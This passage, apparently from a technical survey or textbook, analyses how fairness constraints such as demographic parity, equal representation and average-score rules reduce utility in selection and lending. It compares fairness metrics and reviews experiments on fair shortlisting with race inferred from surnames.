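The loss per member of the pool is therefore at most r₁r₂(s₁ − s₂)D. The gap s₁ − s₂ cannot exceed the total variation distance between the groups, which is the smallest share of one group whose scores would have to change for its distribution to match the other's. If the distributions are nearly identical and scores have a limited range, the loss per candidate from demographic parity must be small. This guarantee does not apply to equal representation when the groups differ in size.

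### A rule about average scores

Jabbari and Wang (2026), in *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections*, study a different fairness rule, which can remove almost all of a selector's utility. In their model, a lender sees each applicant's score x and knows the probability p(x) that the applicant will repay, which rises with the score. A repaid loan earns U⁺ and a default produces a negative amount U⁻, so the expected utility of a loan is

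u(x) = p(x)U⁺ + (1 − p(x))U⁻.

The borrower's score also rises by C⁺ after repayment and falls by the size of C⁻ after a default. The lender can make any number of loans. Without a fairness rule, it lends to everyone whose loan has an expected utility of zero or more.

The rule requires the two groups' average scores to differ by at most α after the loans have changed them. It does not restrict selection rates or shares of places, so it is neither demographic parity nor equal representation. Here α = 0 is the strictest setting, so α works in the opposite direction from Mehrotra and Celis's parameter.

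Jabbari and Wang define the price of fairness as the largest share of utility that the rule can remove in any instance of the problem:

price of fairness = max (1 − best utility under the rule / best utility without it).

They prove that for scores between 0 and 1 the worst-case loss is at least 1 − O(α), meaning 1 minus at most a constant times α. As the permitted gap shrinks towards zero, this loss approaches all of the lender's utility.

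The proof uses two groups of equal size, A and B. Suppose everyone in A has a score of 51 out of 100 and always repays, while everyone in B has a score of 50 and repays half the time. A repaid loan earns 1 and a default loses 1. Repayment raises a borrower's score by 25 points and a default lowers it by 25. Lending to B earns nothing on average and leaves B's average score at 50. Without the rule, the lender lends to everyone in A, whose average score rises to 76.

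If α is 6 points, A's average may rise only to 56, so the lender can lend to a fifth of A and loses 80% of its utility. If α is 1 point, it cannot lend to anyone in A and loses all of its utility. In general, if repayment raises scores by c and the groups start g apart, the lender can lend to at most a fraction (α − g)/c of group A.

The published example uses score changes of 1 on a scale from 0 to 1, which would take scores off the scale. It also sets the loss from a default at 1.1, which lets B's average rise by about 0.05 without reducing utility. The smaller score changes and the loss of 1 used here remove both problems, and the theorem still holds with a different constant.

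Demographic parity would cost the lender nothing here, because it could lend to everyone in both groups and the loans to B would break even. The rule on average scores is expensive because lending helps A's members, the lender can't raise B's average, and it can comply only by turning down profitable applicants. The example also depends on repayment jumping from half the time at a score of 50 to every time at 51, so that a one-point difference in score between the groups makes the largest possible difference in what they are worth to the lender.

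In this construction, no one in A has the same score as anyone in B, so the total variation distance between the groups is 1, its maximum. Jabbari and Wang therefore prove a second theorem, in which the distance can be arbitrarily small and the loss is still 1 − O(α). Suppose each group has 1,000 members, and 990 in each have the same low score and almost no chance of repaying. The other ten have a score of 51 in A and 50 in B, with the same repayment rates as before. The two distributions then differ for only 1% of each group.

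| | Every member differs | Ten in 1,000 differ |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation distance | 1 | 0.01 |
| Utility without the rule (1,000 people per group) | 1,000 | 10 |
| α at which the rule starts to reduce utility | 26 points | 0.26 points |
| α that removes 80% of utility | 6 points | 0.06 points |
| Utility lost per applicant at that α | 0.4 | 0.004 |

The second theorem covers only policies that never lend to people expected both to lose the lender money and end up with a lower score. Removing this restriction would not help the lender here, because a default in A would cancel both the profit from one repaid loan and that loan's effect on A's average.

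A more serious limitation is that α has to be small compared with the share of people who differ. Lending to all ten good applicants in A raises the group's average by only a quarter of a point, so a rule that allows a gap of 1 point has no effect. The constant hidden in O(α) grows as the groups become more alike.

Jabbari and Wang also give conditions that keep the price below 1. Broadly, B must contain enough profitable applicants, and lending to them must raise B's average enough to satisfy the rule. The guarantee is weak, because the minimum utility it secures for the lender is always less than an eighth of the original. In their experiments, the price fell to zero once α was large enough. These experiments used American credit scores and simulated scores, with a repayment probability that rose steadily instead of jumping. Their theorems for repeated selection are also much more favourable.

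### Why similar groups can still lose a large share

The second theorem measures the loss as a percentage, which is one reason it seems to conflict with the quadratic approximation for large pools, where the loss is very small when the groups are similar. The lender loses 80% of its utility, but that is only 8 of 10 units across 2,000 applicants.

The same thing can happen under an ordinary quota. Suppose two groups, A and B, each have 1,000 candidates and compete for ten places. Ten candidates in A score 100, and everyone else in both groups scores 0. The score distributions differ for only 1% of each group, yet equal representation replaces five candidates who score 100 with five who score 0, which halves the total utility from 1,000 to 500. The loss is 0.25 per candidate, the maximum under the bound (0.25 × 0.01 × 100).

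The quadratic approximation fails here because it assumes both groups have candidates close to the common threshold. In this example nobody has a score between 0 and 100, so the first replacement reduces utility as much as the fifth. Similar distributions limit how many replacements demographic parity requires, but the utility lost with each one depends on how many candidates are close to the threshold.

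Half is also the largest possible loss from equal representation with two groups and a fixed number of places. With p groups, the limit is 1 − 1/p, provided that no utility is negative and every group has enough candidates to fill its share. A group that holds s of the n places in the unconstrained optimum keeps all of its selected candidates if s is no more than n/p. Otherwise it keeps its best n/p, whose average score is at least as high as the average of all s, so it retains at least a fraction n/(ps) of its utility. Since s cannot exceed n, this fraction is at least 1/p. With four groups, a selector could therefore lose up to three-quarters of the total. No such limit applies to Jabbari and Wang's lender, because their rule can prevent it from making any profitable loans.

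## Comparing algorithms by utility ratio and risk difference

The losses calculated so far are for the best selection that meets the constraint. An algorithm used in practice may lose more utility by passing over stronger candidates when the constraint doesn't require it, or it may miss the target shares because it has to infer who belongs to which group. Researchers therefore report both how much utility each algorithm keeps and how close it comes to the target shares.

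### The two measures

Mehrotra and Celis define the utility ratio K as

K = E[total utility of the algorithm's selection] / E[total utility of the unconstrained optimum],

where E is the average over many pools drawn at random from the same data. An algorithm with K = 0.9 keeps 90% of the utility available without a rule. Pools with high totals count for more, because the averaging comes before the division. If an algorithm keeps 900 of 1,000 points in one pool and 50 of 100 in another, K is 950/1,100, or 0.86, although the average of the two ratios is 0.7.

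The second measure, the risk-difference score F, compares the selection S with the target shares t:

F(S, t) = 1 − min_ℓ t_ℓ × max_(ℓ,k) ( |S ∩ G_ℓ| / (n t_ℓ) − |S ∩ G_k| / (n t_k) ).

Each fraction divides the number of people selected from group ℓ, |S ∩ G_ℓ|, by the group's target number, n t_ℓ. The formula multiplies the largest difference between any two groups' fractions by the smallest target share, which keeps F between 0 and 1.

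Under equal representation every target is 1/p, so each fraction is p times the group's share of the places. The factor 1/p in front cancels this, leaving

F = 1 − (largest group share − smallest group share).

In the six-place example, the unconstrained optimum has K = 1 by definition and the constrained optimum has F = 1. The other two values depend on the gap between the groups:

| Points added to B's scores | Split without the rule | F without the rule | K under the rule |
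|---|---|---|---|
| +10 | 3–3 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 4–2 | 2/3 | 0.983 |
| −10 | 5–1 | 1/3 | 0.950 |
| −20 | 6–0 | 0 | 0.905 |

With two groups and equal targets, each replacement raises F by 2/n, which is 1/3 here. In the last row, the three replacements raise F from 0 to 1/3, 2/3 and then 1, while K falls from 1 to 0.996, 0.964 and then 0.905. The curve of K against F therefore gets steeper as F increases.

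Most papers use "risk difference" for the raw selection-rate gap, where 0 is the fairest value. Fairlearn's software also returns 0 for parity. Mehrotra and Celis instead use the term for F, where 1 is the fairest value and 0 the least fair, so in their results the algorithm with the highest risk difference is the fairest.

The value of F also depends heavily on the target. In the pool of 80 candidates from A and 20 from B, with ten places, the same selections score as follows:

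| Places for A and B | Selection-rate gap | F, proportional target | F, equal target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 0 | 12.5 points | 0.75 | 0 |
| 9 and 1 | 6.25 points | 0.875 | 0.2 |
| 8 and 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 5 and 5 | 18.75 points | 0.625 | 1 |

Under the proportional target, a selection with nobody from B still scores 0.75. F reaches 0 only if every place goes to the smallest group, so leaving that group out is far from the worst case. If the smallest group's share of the pool is t and the others divide the places in proportion, excluding it gives F = 1 − t/(1 − t). A selection can therefore score above 0.9 while excluding a group that makes up just under an eleventh of the pool. Mehrotra and Celis describe two of their datasets as already fair under a proportional target because the unconstrained optimum scores above 0.9, but that score alone does not show that every small group was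 included.

### Comparing algorithms at equal F

Most fair-selection algorithms have a setting that controls how strictly they enforce the target. Mehrotra and Celis vary α from 0 to 1 for algorithms with upper bounds, and a weight λ from 0 to a large value for the penalty method. At each setting, they average the results over random pools, at least 100 in most tests, and plot K against F. This produces a curve for each algorithm, so readers can compare algorithms at the same value of F.

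Comparing algorithms at the same setting would be meaningless, because α is a fraction and λ is the weight on a penalty. Mehrotra and Celis warn about this when they plot both on one horizontal axis. The same α can also guarantee different values of F in different problems. With two groups, equal targets and known group membership, setting α = 0.8 guarantees that F is at least 0.8. With four groups it guarantees only 0.6, since one group may hold 40% of the places while another holds none.

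The penalty method is less predictable still. It maximises total utility minus

λ × D × (average utility in the pool),

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the actual and target shares, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. Multiplying by the average utility stops λ from depending on whether scores run to 100 or to 1,000. In the six-place example with the original scores, λ = 5 is enough to produce three places for each group, so F = 1. With B's scores 20 points lower, the same λ produces four and two, so F = 2/3. Closing the remaining gap would lose 29 points, and the penalty saved is only about 19.

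One algorithm Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as good on both K and F and better on at least one. For whole curves, this means the dominant algorithm keeps at least as much utility at every level of F. If two curves cross, neither algorithm dominates, and the choice depends on how much disparity the selector will accept. Some curves also end before reaching high values of F. An algorithm that never gets above F = 0.7 may keep much of the utility, but it cannot meet the requirement of a selector who needs 0.85.

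An average F does not show how reliably an algorithm meets the target. An average of 0.9 could come from an algorithm that scores 0.9 every time, or from one that meets the target exactly in nine pools out of ten and gives every place to one group in the tenth. For this reason, Mehrotra and Celis reject constraints that hold only on average, but the F they report is also an average. The error bars on their plots show the uncertainty of the mean, not how often a single selection misses the target badly.

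### Separating the rule's loss from the algorithm's

A low K may reflect an expensive rule or a poor algorithm. On a single pool, the ratio splits into two factors:

K = (U_alg / U_con) × (U_con / U_unc).

U_alg is the utility of the algorithm's selection, U_con is that of the constrained optimum, and U_unc is that of the unconstrained optimum. The first factor, U_alg/U_con, reflects the algorithm's own contribution to the loss. The second, U_con/U_unc, reflects the loss that no algorithm can avoid if it obeys the rule.

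In the six-place pool with B's scores 20 points lower, the second factor is 448/495, or 0.905. Suppose an algorithm selects three people from each group but takes the person from A who scored 80 instead of the one who scored 86. Its total is 442, its first factor is 442/448, or 0.987, and K is 442/495, or 0.893. The rule accounts for 47 of the 53 points lost, and a better algorithm could recover only the other 6.

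The first factor can exceed 1 if the algorithm breaks the equal-representation rule. A selection of four from A and two from B totals 477 points, 6.5% more than the constrained optimum, and has K = 0.964, but its F is only 2/3. The best selection at the same F also totals 477, so the algorithm loses no utility beyond what that F requires, though it does not reach the equal-representation target.

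Mehrotra and Celis prove a guarantee of this kind for their own algorithm, which works from probabilities of group membership. With high probability, its selection has at least as much utility as the constrained optimum, but with p groups and n places it may miss a group's bounds by up to p + 2δn places and select up to p people too many, where δ is a tolerance. With 10,000 places, two groups and δ = 0.05, the guarantee holds with probability of at least 99.8% and allows a miss of 1,002 places. With 100 places, the number in their main tests, the guarantee puts no meaningful limit on the miss under equal representation, because any δ that makes the stated probability positive allows a miss of more than 50 places. The evidence for the algorithm at that size is therefore the measured curves.

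### The utility ratio depends on where zero is

Subtracting 50 points from every score in the same pool does not change the ranking or the selections, and the rule still lowers the total by 47 points. However, the totals fall from 495 and 448 to 195 and 148, so K drops from 0.905 to 0.759. Adding 50 points instead raises K to 0.941. Multiplying every score by the same number does not change K, because the factor cancels.

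K is therefore a meaningful percentage only if zero on the scale means no value. Money has such a zero, but most examination and interview scores do not. A reported 10% loss of utility from a quota may depend more on the examiners' choice of scale than on the candidates.

Image search has a similar difficulty, because the size of the utility loss depends on the formula used for utility. Mehrotra and Celis set the utility of an image at rank r in Google's results to 1/log(1 + r), and found similar results with 100 − r and 100/r. If a rule replaces the first image with the tenth, the tenth has 29%, 91% or 10% of the first image's utility under these three formulas, respectively. The algorithms may still rank in the same order under each formula.

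When utilities can be negative, K can fall below 0 or above 1. Mehrotra and Celis report a negative utility ratio for one algorithm in a simulated hiring test. That algorithm maximised a different quantity, an estimate of what each candidate would have scored if they were of a different race.

Adding a constant to every score does not change how algorithms rank on the same pools at the same F, because each algorithm's total changes by the same amount. Comparing losses across datasets requires a measure that does not depend on the zero point, such as the loss per selected person in standard deviations or the share of the improvement over random selection that the rule preserves. Six people chosen at random from the pool above would total 394.5 points on average, so the unconstrained optimum gains 100.5 points over chance and the constrained optimum gains 53.5. The rule therefore preserves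 53% of the gain, whatever constant the examiners add to the scores. The same 47-point loss gives a K of 0.905 on the original scores.

### Differences and ratios

The selection-rate gap has a weakness of its own when few people are selected. Rates of 51% and 50% differ by one percentage point, and so do rates of 2% and 1%, but in the second case one group's members are twice as likely to be selected. Yeh, Metevier and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing the Relationship Between Difference and Ratio-Based Fairness Metrics*, give the same example for error rates. They prove that

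1 − (smaller rate / larger rate) = (difference between the rates) / (larger rate).

Since the larger rate is at most 1, the left side is at least as large as the difference. A limit on the ratio therefore limits the difference, but a small difference can occur with almost any ratio.

Yeh and colleagues then generated 1.5 million random prediction models for each setting, using data on criminal reoffending and on false political statements. For false positive and false negative rates, the same difference could correspond to a wide range of ratios. For accuracy, the two measures were almost interchangeable, as the formula implies when the larger rate hardly varies. The researchers recommend ratios unless an application gives a reason to prefer differences. They also asked five teams why their papers had used differences to train models, and all five answered that earlier work had done so.

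Their recommendation doesn't account for one advantage of the risk difference. Its size is the same whether one counts the people selected or the people turned away. Selection rates of 2% and 1% differ by one percentage point, as do the rejection rates of 98% and 99%, but the ratio is 0.5 for selection and 0.99 for rejection. Anyone who uses a ratio therefore has to decide which outcome matters.

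The best-known ratio test is the four-fifths rule from United States employment law, which compares the lowest group's selection rate with the highest and treats a ratio below 80% as a warning sign. The gap it permits, in percentage points, shrinks as the selection rate falls. If the higher rate is 50%, the lower may be 10 points below it, but if the higher rate is 5%, the lower may be only 1 point below. According to Fairlearn, failing the test is preliminary evidence of discrimination, not proof. The rule has authority only in US employment law, and software that labels any model "fair" above 80% applies it outside that setting.

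The rule is also erratic with small numbers. In the pool of 100 applicants, the unconstrained optimum has a ratio of 0.44 and fails. Equal representation has a ratio of 0.25, this time to A's disadvantage, and fails by more. Of the eleven ways to divide ten places between the groups, the only one that passes gives eight to A and two to the other group.

F falls between the two approaches. With a proportional target, it divides the selection-rate gap by the overall selection rate, so it does not shrink when places are scarce. For two equal-sized groups with a selection-rate ratio of r, F = 2r/(1 + r). Rates of 2% and 1% give F = 0.67, while 51% and 50% give 0.99. The four-fifths threshold corresponds to F = 0.89.

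Mehrotra and Celis also report selection lift, the ratio version of F. For each group it takes the places received divided by the places due, and then divides the lowest of these fractions by the highest. With two groups and equal targets, selection lift and F always rank selections in the same order. With more groups they can disagree:

| Places for four groups, equal target | F | Selection lift |
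|---|---|---|
| 45, 20, 20, 15 | 0.70 | 0.33 |
| 32, 32, 32, 4 | 0.72 | 0.125 |

F is slightly higher for the second selection because its largest and smallest shares are closer together. Its selection lift is much lower because the last group has an eighth as many places as each of the other groups.

The choice of fairness measure can change which algorithm looks best. Mehrotra and Celis's algorithm had the best curve of K against F in every test, but in the test with four racial groups, the penalty method kept more utility at some levels of selection lift. Mehrotra and Celis attribute this to the constraints, since upper bounds on each group's places exclude different selections than a minimum lift does. An algorithm designed around one measure has an advantage when it is scored on that measure.

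### Less disparity at the same utility

With fixed scores and no ties, any selection with less disparity than the unconstrained optimum also has less utility. This need not hold if utility depends on how candidates later turn out and the scores only predict that. The selector's model then produces a selection well short of the best possible one, and another model might be equally accurate while selecting the groups at more similar rates.

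United States law calls such a model a less discriminatory alternative. In a disparate impact case, the plaintiff first shows that a practice selects groups at different rates. The defendant can answer that the practice serves a business need, and the plaintiff can then propose an alternative that serves the need equally well and is less discriminatory. In *Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024) argue that such an alternative almost always exists, because many models with equal performance make different predictions about individuals. Courts disagree about how effective the alternative must be. According to *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024), some require it to be "equally effective", while the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission has suggested "comparably effective". The looser standard would allow a small drop in the employer's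 utility.

Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, examine how far this idea can go. They measure a firm's utility as

U = (share of suitable people selected) − λ × (share of unsuitable people selected),

where λ is now the weight on unsuitable people. A perfect rule has U = 1, but it selects the groups at different rates if a larger fraction of one group is suitable. They prove that a rule with no disparity and at least the same utility exists exactly when the original rule's utility is no higher than

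U* = 1 − min(n₁/n₊, λn₂/n₋) × (b₁ − b₂).

Here n₁ and n₂ are the group sizes, n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of suitable and unsuitable people, and b₁ and b₂ are the fractions of each group who are suitable, with b₁ the larger.

The paper's example has 15 suitable and 20 unsuitable people in group 1, and 5 suitable and 10 unsuitable people in group 2. The perfect rule selects 43% of group 1 and 33% of group 2. A firm could close this gap by rejecting suitable people from group 1, which would lower utility by 0.167 when λ = 1, or by accepting unsuitable people from group 2, which would lower utility by 0.048. The formula uses the smaller loss, so U* is 0.952. Any rule with a utility of 0.952 or less has an alternative with no disparity and at least as much utility.

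The second option selects more people, which is impossible when the number of places is fixed. With 20 places, parity means selecting 14 people from group 1 and 6 from group 2, so an unsuitable person from group 2 replaces a suitable person from group 1, and utility falls to 0.917. The threshold is lower than before, but few real prediction models come close to it, so the argument that parity must reduce utility is seldom arithmetically sound.

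The alternative is harder to find in practice, because the proof assumes that someone already knows who is suitable. Laufer and colleagues show that if no two applicants are identical, a plaintiff can construct a rule that is perfectly accurate on the firm's old data and has no disparity among its recent applicants. The rule selects everyone in the old data who turned out well and everyone in the new data, so it would be useless to the firm. More realistic models can overfit in the same way, and the firm often cannot check their accuracy on recent applicants. A lender, for example, never learns whether the people it rejected would have repaid. Laufer and colleagues therefore require a reasonable projection that the alternative will be at least as accurate and clearly less disparate in future, and the court must judge whether the projection is reasonable.

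Laufer and colleagues also show that deciding whether any improvement exists is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case quickly. This is true even when the firm knows the whole population. A selector who can use group membership can rank each group separately, but one who can use only other characteristics has to accept or reject everyone with the same characteristics together. Balancing the group totals is then like finding numbers on a list that add up to an exact sum. This difficulty is a weak defence for a firm, because the paper also gives an efficient method that comes as close as desired to the least disparate rule when the firm has full information. The hardness result therefore matters little if the law ignores trivial improvements.

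A simple search gives some idea of what is achievable without full information. Laufer and colleagues trained 10,000 versions of a model by resampling the training data or changing the random seed. They drew 100 of them, chose the one with the smallest selection-rate gap on a second set of data, and measured it on a third. They repeated the draw 2,000 times. On the Adult dataset, where the task is to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year, the average changes were:

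| Model and search | Change in selection-rate gap | Change in utility | How often the search found the least disparate of the 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree, resampling | −4.5 points | −0.011 | 73% |
| Logistic regression, resampling | −1.7 points | −0.019 | 64% |
| Random forest, resampling | −1.0 points | +0.012 | 37% |
| Random forest, new seeds | −0.6 points | +0.013 | 30% |

The random forest, the most accurate of the three models, became slightly less disparate and slightly more useful. But the gap shrank by about one point or less, and the larger reductions came with lower average utility. On a smaller German credit dataset, the search did not reliably find the least disparate model. It succeeded between 0.4% and 1.8% of the time, compared with 1% for a random guess. Because the 2,000 repetitions reused the same test data, they show how much the result depends on which models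 the firm happens to draw, but not how well it would carry over to new applicants.

Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *Fundamental Limits in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, the first version of the same work, prove that an alternative can reduce disparity without reducing the firm's utility and still harm consumers, including members of the disadvantaged group. For example, a lender might narrow the gap by making loans whose default it can afford but the borrowers cannot. The remedy is to require that the alternative also not reduce consumers' utility, which depends on λ, how much a default hurts them. An alternative that passes this test at two values of λ passes at every value in between, so a firm does not need to know λ exactly.

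### One scoring formula for everyone

Cai (2026), in *Generalizing Fair Top-k Selection*, approaches the problem through the scoring formula. Separate cut-offs for each group may be legally risky, so the selector keeps one formula and one cut-off but changes the weights, for example between school grades and test scores, until the top k candidates meet the rule. The objective is to minimise the utility loss

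1 − (utility of the fair selection) / (utility of the original selection),

with both utilities measured by the original weights. On a single pool this equals 1 − K.

In Cai's example, five candidates compete for two places, with equal weights on two attributes. The best pair totals 1.45. Changing the weights to 0.6 and 0.4 produces a tie for second place, and the two possible pairs total 1.425 and 1.4 under the original weights. The loss is 1.7% or 3.4%, depending on how the selector breaks the tie. No weights can do better than the constrained optimum, and in the two-factor split, any shortfall from it comes from using one formula for everyone.

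Earlier methods looked for the fair weights closest to the original ones. Cai points out that these always lie on the edge of the fair region, so a slight move back towards the original weights violates the fairness constraint. The utility loss depends only on who is selected, and a range of weights usually selects the same people. The selector can therefore choose weights from the middle of that range, where small changes don't change who is selected.

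When there are many protected groups and many candidates share the cut-off score, even checking whether some way of breaking the ties satisfies every group's bounds is NP-hard. With a few groups, few places to fill and two or three attributes, Cai's method runs in time nearly proportional to the number of candidates.

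## A race-balanced shortlist that cost up to a third of total utility

Mehrotra and Celis simulated a hiring site that had to shortlist equal numbers of White, Black, Asian and Hispanic candidates. The algorithms they tested produced shortlists with up to 33% less utility than the unconstrained optimum. The site had the candidates' surnames but not their race, so the algorithms had to rely on guesses about race. The 33% loss includes the effect of those guesses as well as that of the equal-representation rule.

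### Race as a probability

Selectors often have no reliable record of candidates' race or gender. Candidates may decline to state them, the law may forbid asking, and images on the web aren't labeled with them. Institutions then infer these attributes from other data. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, for example, has used surnames and addresses to estimate borrowers' race when checking whether lenders comply with fair lending rules.

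In Mehrotra and Celis's model, each candidate i has a probability q_iℓ of belonging to each group ℓ. For example, if 30% of people with a certain surname are Black, a candidate with that surname has a 0.3 probability of being Black, unless the selector has other information that changes the estimate. Mehrotra and Celis assume that these probabilities are correct and that one candidate's race is independent of another's.

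The selector cannot check a quota directly, because nobody knows the true groups. Mehrotra and Celis replace it with what they call the denoised programme:

maximise Σ w_i x_i, subject to Σ x_i = n and L_ℓ − δn ≤ Σ q_iℓ x_i ≤ U_ℓ + δn for every group ℓ.

The sum of q_iℓ x_i is the expected number of people selected from group ℓ, so ten selected candidates who each have a 0.3 probability of belonging to the group count as three. The true constrained optimum has the right number of people from each group, but their probabilities may add up to slightly more or less than that number. A large enough tolerance δ still allows that selection, so the best solution to the denoised programme has at least as much utility.

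Even deciding whether any selection satisfies these conditions is NP-hard with two groups, because the probabilities may have to add up to an exact total. The algorithm avoids this by first letting x_i be any number from 0 to 1, which turns the problem into a linear programme that computers solve quickly. It takes a solution at a corner of the feasible region, where at most p candidates have a fractional x_i. With 1,000 candidates and four groups, at least 996 are fully in or fully out. The algorithm then selects everyone with a positive x_i, which cannot lower utility but may lengthen the shortlist by up to p people.

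When groups are known, a fixed bonus for candidates from the under-represented group enforces a quota. The fractional solution multiplies this bonus by each candidate's probability of belonging to that group.

Suppose the bonus is $100,000 and utility is measured in income. A candidate with an income of $140,000 and a 90% probability of belonging to the group has an adjusted score of $230,000. Another candidate, with an income of $190,000 and a 30% probability, scores $220,000 and loses the place. If both actually belong to the group, the selector has lost $50,000 in utility because it didn't know their membership for certain.

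### The guarantee at 100 places

The guarantee allows the algorithm to miss each group's bounds by up to p + 2δn places, and it holds with probability at least 1 − 4p exp(−δ²n/3). For the shortlist of 100 with four groups, that minimum is 1 − 16 exp(−100δ²/3), which is above zero only if δ exceeds √(3 ln 16 / 100), or about 0.29.

| δ | Guaranteed probability | Permitted miss, in places |
|---|---|---|
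| 0.10 | none | 24 |
| 0.20 | none | 44 |
| 0.29 | 3% | 62 |
| 0.30 | 20% | 64 |
| 0.42 | 96% | 88 |

Each group's target is 25 places. A permitted miss of 62 places would let one group take 87, and a permitted miss of 88 would allow any allocation.

The actual uncertainty is much smaller. If the probabilities are correct and the expected number from each group is 25, the actual number has a standard deviation of at most √(100 × 0.25 × 0.75), or 4.3 places. The standard deviation would be that large only if surnames carried no information and every selected candidate had a 25% chance of belonging to the group. Even then, the actual number would be within about nine places of the target roughly 95% of the time.

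Mehrotra and Vishnoi (2022) prove in *Fair Ranking with Noisy Protected Attributes* that, for some sets of probabilities, no algorithm can reduce the error from this uncertainty below a certain limit. For a cap of 25 places and a 5% chance of failure, their formula gives an excess of about 18%, or four to five places. A selector who needs exactly 25 people from each group has to find out which group each candidate belongs to.

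### The surname experiment

For each trial, Mehrotra and Celis drew 1,000 surnames from the 2010 United States census list, with common names more likely to be drawn. The list covers 151,671 surnames that occur at least 100 times and gives the racial breakdown of the people who have each one. They drew each candidate's true race from that breakdown and hid it from the algorithms. They drew each candidate's utility from the 2018 distribution of family incomes for that race, as a stand-in for previous salary. The target was 25 places for each of the four groups.

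They compared five algorithms. Blind selects the 100 people with the highest incomes. FairExpec, their own method, uses each candidate's individual probabilities of belonging to each race. The other three first label everyone with their most likely race. Thrsh treats these labels as true and caps the number selected from each group, while MultObj penalizes missing the target. FairExpecGrp allows for errors in the labels but gives everyone with the same label the same probabilities, so it cannot distinguish a surname whose holders are 51% Black from one whose holders are 95% Black.

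| Algorithm | Highest average F over 100 trials |
|---|---|
| Blind | 0.28 |
| MultObj | 0.70 |
| Thrsh | 0.79 |
| FairExpecGrp | 0.84 |
| FairExpec | 0.89 |

An F of 0.89 means that the largest and smallest groups differed by 11 places on average. Chance could explain much of this. If surnames carried no information and every expected count were 25, the average difference would be about 10 places, giving an F of about 0.90. But surnames do carry information, which should reduce the chance variation, so FairExpec probably also missed the target systematically.

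One likely reason is that the probabilities were based on surnames alone. The model requires them to account for utility too, because a candidate's income is evidence about race. Suppose equal numbers of Black and White candidates have a certain surname, and very high incomes are twice as common among the White ones. A candidate with that surname and a very high income then has a two-thirds chance of being White. An algorithm that uses a probability of one half will underestimate how many White candidates it selects.

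### Where the third went

The 33% loss is the largest across the algorithms, and Mehrotra and Celis attribute it to how much the constrained selection differs from the unconstrained one. Without a rule, some races would receive roughly 7% of the places, and equal representation requires about four times as many. These numbers fit Blind's score. If three groups each had 7 of 100 places and the fourth had 79, the gap between the largest and smallest would be 72 places, F would be 0.28, and the rule would require 54 replacements.

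If each of the 54 replacements lowered utility by a tenth of the average selected candidate's income, the total would fall by only about 5%. For the total to fall by 33%, the average replacement has to lower utility by about 61% of that income, so the selector must be reaching far down the income lists of the smaller groups.

Group size is one reason for the large utility loss. Mehrotra and Celis used 1,000 candidates here instead of the 500 in most of their tests, because a smaller pool might not have contained 25 people of every race. The smallest group was therefore probably not much more than 5% of the pool, and equal representation would require selecting about half of that group.

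A rough model separates the effects of group size and income. Suppose the pool has about the same racial make-up as the United States in 2010, the selector knows everyone's race, and incomes in each group follow an exponential distribution (a simple skewed curve) with that group's actual mean.

| | White | Hispanic | Black | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean family income in the data | $100,169 | $71,565 | $70,504 | $118,421 |
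| Candidates in the pool (assumed) | 660 | 170 | 120 | 50 |
| Places without a rule | 77.6 | 8.5 | 5.7 | 8.2 |
| Places under equal representation | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Share of the group selected under the rule | 3.8% | 14.7% | 20.8% | 50% |

The model reproduces Blind's F of 0.28, and equal representation lowers total utility by 18%. If all four groups had the same income distribution, the loss would still be 13%, so most of it comes from differences in group size. The clearest example is Asian candidates, who have the highest mean income. The 25 selected make up half their group and average about $200,000, while the 25 White candidates selected are the top 4% of their group and average about $428,000.

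In the same model, proportional representation would lower utility by only about 2%, which supports the view that the equal target causes most of the loss. This is consistent with Mehrotra and Celis's remark that their unconstrained selections already score above 0.9 when the target is proportional. The model's unconstrained selection scores 0.94, although it takes 11.8% of White candidates and only 4.8% of Black candidates.

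The model's 18% loss is well below 33%, perhaps partly because real incomes do not follow an exponential curve. Uncertainty about race should explain another part of the difference. In a separate simulation by Mehrotra and Celis, every algorithm's utility fell as they made the race labels less reliable. They do not report how much of the 33% loss perfect labels would have avoided.

The loss also depends on using family income as the measure of a candidate's value, though family income can include a spouse's earnings and varies with age and region. The source data put every family above $200,000 in one category, so they provide little information about differences among the top earners, who fill most of an unconstrained shortlist. The candidates are synthetic, and the calculation does not include job performance. The experiment shows how much family income is lost under an equal-representation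 rule in this pool, which may be quite different from the job performance an employer would lose.

### When a quota on inferred labels backfires

A second experiment by Mehrotra and Celis shows that constraints can make representation worse when an algorithm treats faulty labels as correct. They generated 500 candidates, about 40% of them from a minority, and gave both groups the same distribution of utility. The algorithms had to select 100 candidates, half from each group. About 40% of those labelled as minority belonged to the majority, while about 10% of those labelled as majority belonged to the minority.

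With no constraint, all the algorithms had an F of about 0.81. At the strictest setting, Thrsh and MultObj fell below 0.7, while FairExpec and FairExpecGrp rose above 0.92.

The error rates explain the fall. In a shortlist with 50 people from each label, about 30 of those labelled minority and 5 of those labelled majority are true minority candidates. The total of 35 gives an F of 0.70, while the unconstrained selection would have contained about 40. Because the labels had marked nearly 64% of the pool as minority, the minority appeared to be over-represented, and the quota took places away from the people most likely to be minority candidates.

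An algorithm given the error rates can correct for them by selecting 80 people labelled as minority and 20 labelled as majority, which gives an expected 48 + 2 = 50 true minority candidates. The correction lowers utility because the selector has to go further down one list. With utilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, the loss is about 1.3%, compared with 0.5% if the selector knew everyone's group. Noise more than doubles the loss from the rule here, but both losses are small because the groups have similar sizes and equal utilities.

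FairExpec's advantage over FairExpecGrp appears when utilities differ between groups. In a third experiment, this time with a proportional target, Mehrotra and Celis selected 100 of 2,000 candidates from a synthetic hiring dataset in which Black candidates had lower average utility. They raised the probability of flipping each race label from 0 to 0.5. FairExpec's F stayed above 0.94 throughout, while FairExpecGrp's fell towards Blind's 0.74.

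FairExpecGrp fails here because it treats everyone with the same label as equally likely to be Black. In these data, people wrongly labelled as Black tend to have higher utility, so choosing the highest-utility people with that label selects many who are mislabelled.

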